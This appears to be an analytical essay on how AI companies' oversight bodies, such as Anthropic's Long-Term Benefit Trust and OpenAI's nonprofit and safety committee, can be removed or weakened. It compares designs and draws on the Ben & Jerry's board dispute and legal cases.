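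Morley and colleagues defended the override as a failsafe. The trust was new, and its drafters, who described it as a "modest experiment", could not know how trustees with no financial stake would behave. Without the override, stockholders would have no remedy if trustees used their power foolishly but within the rules. The drafters made the override's threshold rise over time, so that the trust would become harder to change as people gained experience with it and AI became more powerful.

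Investors had reason to want such a clause, because they were putting money into a company whose board would eventually answer to five people they did not know. Anthropic quite possibly could not have raised the money on other terms.

But stockholders can use the failsafe against good trustees as well as bad ones. They are probably more likely to reach 85% against trustees who delayed a reckless launch than against trustees who elected an incompetent friend, because more money is at stake.

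The certificate answered part of Stein-Perlman's objection. After reading it, Stein-Perlman called the absence of obvious loopholes "a small positive update", and later tentatively found the thresholds very reasonable. Majorities of 75% and 85% are high, so "powerless" is too strong a word for trustees who can replace most of the board and whom opponents can stop only through a large, public vote. Stein-Perlman still objected that the trust agreement was secret and that the trustees were leaving seats empty.

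Anthropic kept the trust agreement secret for three years. On October 22, 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. Four days later the company filed its registration statement, and Rijo lists the trust agreement and the founders' agreement among the attached documents.

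Some documents still seem to be missing. loops had asked Anthropic to publish a Voting Agreement that the trust appears to be party to, because it might require the trustees to choose directors in a certain way. Rijo's list includes a stockholders' agreement but nothing called a Voting Agreement, and it omits the separate contract on the trustees' access to information. The trustees also don't have to publish how they voted on a director, or why.

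### How the trustees have used their power

The trustees have mostly been slow to elect directors. They were due to elect their first in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce their choice until May 2024. It was Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent. Kreps was still the only director they had chosen when they gained the right to elect three of the five in November 2024. Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, followed in May 2025, and Chris Liddell in February 2026.

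In April 2026 the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, and their directors outnumbered the others for the first time, by four to three. Kreps resigned in May, presumably over a conflict of interest, according to loops. His seat was still empty in October. The trustees had held a board majority for at most seven weeks in the nearly two years since they gained the right to one.

Some of the delay may be justified. Few people are qualified to oversee a leading AI company, and many of them work for its competitors, suppliers or customers. But the trustees could have reduced the damage by keeping a list of candidates who had already agreed to serve, and they have little excuse for not having one, since the trust's only power is to appoint directors.

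The trustees have also been slow to fill vacancies. Jason Matheny, the head of the research institute RAND, left the trust in December 2023. Paul Christiano left in April 2024, and more than two years later joined the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI. Neither had a successor until June 2025, when Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, became a trustee.

By October 2026, Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was the only one of the five original trustees still serving. The others were Fontaine; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in July; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Stubbs joined days before the registration statement (Kahn, 2026). Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, had joined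 earlier in the year but was no longer a trustee. The fifth seat was empty, so a vote could end in a two-two tie.

The four trustees are distinguished people who don't depend on Anthropic for their reputations, which should make them harder to intimidate. But unlike Christiano, none of them is mainly an AI safety researcher. Mowshowitz sees the trust as a body for good governance, not AI safety, and the current membership supports that view. The trustees can probably recognize a dishonest chief executive, but they may find it harder to judge whether a safety test is too weak and will have to rely on experts for that.

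The trustees do have one regular public outlet. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which the company assesses its own progress toward its mission, ends with a commentary from the trust. Anthropic plans to publish such a report every year, although Delaware law requires only a statement to stockholders every two years. The trustees could use the commentary to warn the public about a dispute without removing anyone.

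The plan for the Class F share gave the trust's directors a chance to use their power. The board must pass a resolution before the certificate can be changed, and at the time it had three directors from the trust and three others. Dario Amodei could not have broken a tie, because he had a conflict of interest in a plan to give the founders half the votes. If the board voted while the seat was empty, at least one of the trust's directors must therefore have supported the plan. They may have thought the founders safer than public investors, and they may also have won concessions in return, but neither they nor the trustees have publicly explained the decision.

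## What it takes to remove or abolish each kind of body

Google closed its advisory council with an announcement, whereas Anthropic's stockholders would need a large supermajority to override the company's trust.

### One dispute, six bodies

Suppose an AI company has seven directors, and its oversight body has blocked the release of a new model. The delay costs the company $200 million a month. The chief executive and the holders of 70% of the ordinary stock want to get rid of the body, and they intend to do it legally.

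The table assumes that the nonprofit has OpenAI's terms, that the trust with an LLC has Meta's, and that the trust with director-electing stock has the 85% override that Anthropic used before its public offering.

| Form | First legal step | Consent needed | Likely time | Who could sue to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee | A board resolution to dissolve it | Four of the seven directors, if all attend | A day or two | A stockholder, on the company's behalf |
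| Advisory council | The chief executive withdraws its charter | Nobody else's | An afternoon | Nobody, though members could claim unpaid fees |
| Panel under a contract with another company | A proposal to amend the contract | The other company's | Days if it agrees, otherwise until the contract ends | The other company |
| Nonprofit parent | A proposal that the nonprofit give up its special shares | A majority of the nonprofit's directors | About a month, including notice to the attorney general | The attorney general |
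| Trust with an LLC | Dismissal of trustees when their terms allow it | The company's, then that of the trustees it appoints | Up to 18 months | An enforcer, if a court appoints one |
| Trust with director-electing stock | A stockholder vote to amend the trust agreement | 85% of the votes, so 70% is too few | One to three months | The trustees |

The committee has slightly more protection than the table shows. If its three members vote together, the chief executive needs the votes of all four other directors. If one of them refuses, the stockholders can still remove directors without cause and elect replacements. In a private company, they can usually do this within days by signing a written consent. Many listed companies ban written consents, so their stockholders would have to wait, possibly for months, for a meeting.

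A panel created by contract lasts as long as the other company in the contract wants it. But the AI company could break the contract by releasing the model without the panel's approval and paying damages, unless the other company gets an injunction first. If a court would award $50 million and another month of delay would cost more than that, breaking the contract is cheaper.

Under the nonprofit, the 70% have no vote on the matter. The chief executive has to persuade a majority of the nonprofit's directors. At the OpenAI Foundation in October 2026, a majority was six people.

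With the LLC, waiting 18 months would cost the company $3.6 billion, so it would more likely negotiate, or release the model and leave the trustees to sue.

Shareholders with 70% cannot override the last trust, which takes 85%. But 70% would be just enough if the founders held a share like Anthropic's Class F and voted it with those shareholders. It would be easier for the chief executive to persuade one of the trust's four directors to change sides. The board could then release the model by four votes to three, and the trust would remain unchanged.

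### How Ben & Jerry's board lost its power

A company can defeat an oversight body without abolishing it. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes how this happened at Ben & Jerry's.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that a special board would look after the brand and its social mission. Independent directors held nine of the board's eleven seats and chose their own successors. Unilever kept control of finances and operations and appointed the chief executive. The arrangement worked without open conflict for two decades. The board says it stopped Unilever from closing a factory in Vermont.

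In July 2021 the board of Ben & Jerry's decided to end sales in the West Bank, and the company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive added a promise that the company would stay in Israel. In June 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank. The board sued, but the transfer had already gone through.

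The two sides settled that December and were back in court by 2024. In June 2025 Unilever stopped paying about $5 million a year to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which it accused of resisting an audit. It then moved its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum, which imposed a nine-year term limit on the independent directors that counted years they had already served. The limit disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The rest resigned because they refused to sign Magnum's code of conduct. Only the parent company's two appointees remained on the board.

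Magnum says it will appoint a new independent chair, so the board still exists. The former directors had a contract, most of the seats and the right to choose their successors, but they did not control the chief executive, the money or, apparently, the bylaws. In early 2026 they asked a court to let them challenge the bylaw changes.

### Seats, mandates and information

Leaving seats empty works best against a body with a narrow majority. Anthropic's trust needed only one vacancy to lose its control of the board. Bodies that appoint their own members don't need the company to fill their seats, but they can be slow to do it. A deadline for filling a seat helps, especially if a court can fill it once the deadline passes.

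Adding board seats can have the same effect. According to Fried and Reiter, Anthropic's certificate in early 2026 barred any change to the size of the board without the trust's consent, unless the change added seats and the trust elected at least half of them.

Choosing compliant successors takes longer than removing members or abolishing the body, but it attracts less attention. Board committees, most advisory councils and Meta's trust are vulnerable to this because the company or its board makes the appointments. A body that elects its own members is better protected until management's allies gain a majority, after which they can use the same rule to keep independent people out.

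A company may be able to narrow a body's mandate just by rewriting the rules the body applies, as Meta did in January 2025. A panel can resist this if its contract fixes the safety test and the passing score. A trust that elects directors is safer still, because its power does not depend on a list of reviewable decisions.

Managers can weaken almost any form of oversight body by withholding information from it. Directors can go to court for company records, so board committees and trust-elected directors are better placed than outside panels. But directors have to know that something is happening before they can seek records about it. Fried and Reiter note that OpenAI's board learned about the release of ChatGPT only afterwards. A rule that managers must report every failed safety test within two days would help more than a general right to ask questions.

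### Money, mergers and moving the work

A body with its own staff is vulnerable to funding cuts if the company pays for it year by year. Meta's trust is better protected because it holds money that Meta cannot take back. A committee of directors can keep meeting on very little money, but without a budget it cannot pay for independent tests.

A company can also move the work that the body oversees, as Unilever did with its Israeli business and Google did with DeepMind's health app. An AI company might license a blocked model to a partner, which then releases it. Whether the body has a say depends on the wording of its mandate. OpenAI's safety committee oversees the group's "controlled affiliates", so it would still oversee a new subsidiary but might not oversee an independent licensee.

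A company's directors and a majority of its voting stock can also eliminate a trust's special share through a merger. They can approve a merger with an empty company that they have just created, under an agreement that turns every old share into cash or something else. Section 242 gives a class of stock a separate vote on certificate amendments that harm it, but a merger is not an amendment. In a 1989 case about Warner Communications, the Court of Chancery held that a similar veto in a certificate did not cover a merger. Investors in Avatex won in 1998 because the company's certificate covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

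Reincorporation in another state raises the same problem. Since August 2022, a Delaware company has needed approval from only a majority of its voting stock to convert to a company of another state, such as Nevada. Before that, the vote had to be unanimous. The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, proposed converting to a Nevada company in 2024. Its certificate required a two-thirds vote for some amendments, and a stockholder argued that the conversion needed two-thirds as well. The Court of Chancery disagreed because the clause did not mention conversions.

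A merger and a conversion both start with a board resolution, so a nonprofit or trust that elects most of the directors can normally block either one. It may not be able to if one of those directors' seats is empty and the chief executive breaks ties. The certificate should therefore give the special share its own vote on any merger or conversion. An ordinary contract is less vulnerable because the new company normally inherits the old one's obligations.

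### Pressure from staff and investors

No legal document can stop employees from resigning. OpenAI's directors had the votes to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 but gave way. Even Mira Murati, whom they had just appointed interim chief executive, signed the employees' letter against them. According to Fried and Reiter, an executive told the directors that letting the company die could not be their duty, and one director replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission.

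Employees' threats to leave work best on people who need the staff's continued cooperation. Directors need it, whether a nonprofit, a trust or ordinary stockholders elected them. Outside reviewers paid from a separate fund need it less. Whether employees make the threat also depends on the decision. They will threaten to leave over the dismissal of a popular chief executive, but probably not over a six-week delay to one model.

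Investors can threaten to withhold further money from a company whose oversight body takes any of the six forms. A company that has to raise billions every year faces this threat every year. The body can reduce the threat by telling investors, before they buy, what it may do, so that they cannot later say they were surprised.

### Combining forms

Combining forms helps if an opponent has to defeat every layer, but makes matters worse if defeating one is enough. Suppose a body has three layers, and each would withstand a serious attack 90% of the time. If all three must hold, the body survives about 73% of attacks. If any one of them is enough, it survives 99.9%. (The real figures would be closer together, since a crisis that breaks one layer often weakens the others.)

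The company's directors cannot dissolve OpenAI's safety committee because it belongs to the nonprofit parent. But the committee's veto now depends on the nonprofit's board, a contract with the company, and employees who keep the committee informed. If any of these fails, the veto may be useless. Even if the company won over the nonprofit, it would still have to deal with the attorney general.

Meta's trust prevents the company from closing the LLC, but Meta can dismiss the trustees. Anthropic's trust protects the board seats of the directors on the safety committee, but not the committee itself.

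A company could make a safety committee harder to remove by writing it into the certificate of incorporation, giving a trust a veto over changes to that clause, and putting three years of the committee's budget into a separate fund. To remove the committee, its opponents would then need a board resolution, a stockholder vote and the trustees' approval, and they could not cut off its money for three years. This arrangement would also create more paperwork and make deadlock more likely.

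### Why make a body hard to dissolve?

The argument for protecting an oversight body has six premises.

1. An AI company will sometimes want to release a model that is profitable for the company but too dangerous for everyone else.
2. The people with the power to abolish the body, mainly executives and stockholders, will profit from the release.
3. They will therefore want to abolish the body most when it blocks such a model.
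4. If they can do so quickly, the body will fail when it matters, or its members will expect this and approve the model.
5. The body will be right often enough that the harm it prevents outweighs the cost of its mistakes.
6. Nobody else, such as a regulator, will reliably prevent the harm in time.

If all six are true, a company should make its oversight body hard to dissolve.

Anyone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous can fairly easily accept the first three claims. For the fourth, Roosevelt Forward's *Beyond Statements* offers evidence from companies outside AI that dropped their diversity programs, and argues that values do not last if they depend only on current leaders' commitment. Individuals do sometimes put values before profit, as Beatrice Dixon did when she sold the Honey Pot Company for $380 million to a buyer who promised to preserve its values, although she could have sold it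 for $450 million. But a later owner can reverse that kind of decision unless something in the company's structure prevents it.

Most of the disagreement is about the last two premises.

### Accountability, error and capture

Fried and Reiter call people in these positions “agents without principals”. Stockholders can replace ordinary directors who do badly, but nobody can replace a self-appointing board. Its goal is also too vague for anyone to measure its success or tie pay to it. Critics usually fear that such people will do too little and give in to investors. Fried and Reiter add that these people may do too much, harming both investors and the cause they serve.

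Fried and Reiter give Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI as examples of boards whose decisions backfired. The Ben & Jerry's board wanted to end sales in the West Bank, but a licensee can now sell there permanently. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value soon after the 2021 announcement, although it had also published disappointing results. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman at least partly over safety, but he returned, and Murati and Ilya Sutskever eventually left to start competing companies.

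The Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI disputes are only two cases, and they are weak evidence against a safety body that is hard to dissolve. Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of them. Ben & Jerry's directors took a position on an international conflict, which a body that can only delay dangerous models could not do. Both boards also lost, since Unilever got around the Ben & Jerry's board within a year and OpenAI's directors lasted four days. One could equally conclude that the boards needed more protection, or needed to use their power more carefully.

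Fried and Reiter have a better objection to the fifth premise. If one company holds back a dangerous product, a competitor without an oversight body may release something similar, and the public gains little. They note that Anthropic decided in February 2026 that it would no longer pause work on a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. The objection is strong when competitors are close behind, but weaker when the body has found a fault that its own company can fix in a month.

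Capture by insiders is the more serious risk. Rules against dissolution protect whoever holds the seats, including friends of the chief executive. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many people on both of OpenAI's boards, “it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits”. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, described the choice of Anthropic's five trustees as “a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals”. A captured body that nobody can dissolve may be worse than none, because regulators and the public might rely on it. A company should decide who appoints the members before it makes the body permanent.

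### Will profit win anyway?

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, doubts that any private structure can resist pressure for profit for long. His *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) draws five lessons and a warning from the crisis at OpenAI. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, credits him with first applying the term *amoral drift* to AI companies. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had used it in 2017 for the way public companies gradually give up their social commitments.

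Suppose shares in a careful AI company cost $100, and a bidder who plans to cut safety testing offers $120. A teacher who owns 50 shares would gain $1,000 by selling. Those 50 shares will not decide whether the bid succeeds, so the teacher can sell without feeling responsible for the result. If most stockholders think this way, the bidder wins, even though most of them would have preferred the careful company. Managers who expect such a bid may cut safety testing themselves to raise the share price before anyone makes an offer.

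Tallarita emphasized that AI companies depend on large investments. Because of this, Tallarita wrote in a passage that Fried and Reiter quote, “even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive”. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) reports Tallarita's warning about catastrophe: once an AI system becomes uncontrollable, it will be too late for a safety-minded board to “pull the plug”. In this view, good corporate governance can help during a transition, but only governments can manage such risks in the long term.

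Tallarita returned to the subject after Anthropic filed for its public offering, in a November 10 podcast episode, *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026). Frazier and Tallarita discussed what would make a commitment to safety last even when it is “in stark tension with profit”. They considered Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, its trustees without a financial stake and its unusual classes of stock.

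One reply is that these structures block the takeover in the example, because a bidder who bought all the ordinary stock of Anthropic or OpenAI still could not choose most of the directors.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that AI companies have guarded against the wrong people, and that the main pressure comes from "superstakeholders", meaning employees with shares and technology companies that supply both money and computing power. OpenAI's crisis fits this account well, since Microsoft had no vote and most of the employees who threatened to leave had no formal power over the board. A company could reduce this pressure by paying its safety staff without using shares or by buying computing power from several suppliers, though both would be expensive.

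Another reply accepts that drift happens but questions how fast. Tallarita accepts that corporate governance can help during a transition, and a structure that holds for five years could give legislatures time to act. OpenAI's safety committee had formally requested two delays by May 2026, so profit had not made it useless by then. Tallarita is probably right about the long term. That is a reason to want regulation as well, but it doesn't justify making oversight bodies easy to abolish in the meantime.

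### Rising thresholds, sunset dates and public enforcers

Some designs try to protect a body without making its mistakes permanent, such as the rising threshold that Morley and colleagues defended for Anthropic's override. Its weakness is that it rose on a fixed date, whatever the trustees had done. It reached 85% in November 2025, five months before the trust's directors first formed a majority of the board, so stockholders lost the easier override before they had seen the trust use its main power. A company could instead raise the threshold only after the trustees have controlled the board for two years.

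Fried and Reiter think investors would be unlikely to use such an override if humanity were really in danger, partly because they would fear public criticism. That seems too hopeful, because investors would first have to agree that the danger was real while managers told them it was not. The teacher with 50 shares could also vote for the override as easily as sell to the bidder, and for the same reason.

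A *sunset date* ends an arrangement unless somebody renews it. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large pension funds, wants companies to end founders' extra voting rights within seven years of a public offering. If an oversight body had such a date, a company could delay a dispute until the body expired. Limiting the members' terms and letting the body continue would be safer, provided the limit is set from the beginning. If Unilever and Ben & Jerry's had agreed on nine-year terms in 2000, Magnum could not have used a new limit to remove the chair during a dispute.

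A company cannot easily dissolve a body with a *public enforcer*, but the members still have to answer to somebody, which at OpenAI means the two attorneys general. Fried and Reiter suspect these officials may lack the will, means or political influence to do the job well, and cite a 2024 article in which Tallarita described attorneys general as too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits properly.

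A purpose trust has no public enforcer by default, but its agreement could require the company to notify a public official 90 days before any override takes effect. The official could then publish an objection or, if the agreement gave the office standing, sue. In the hypothetical dispute, the 90-day wait would cost the company about $600 million. The agreement could shorten the wait if an independent laboratory had tested the model and found it safe.
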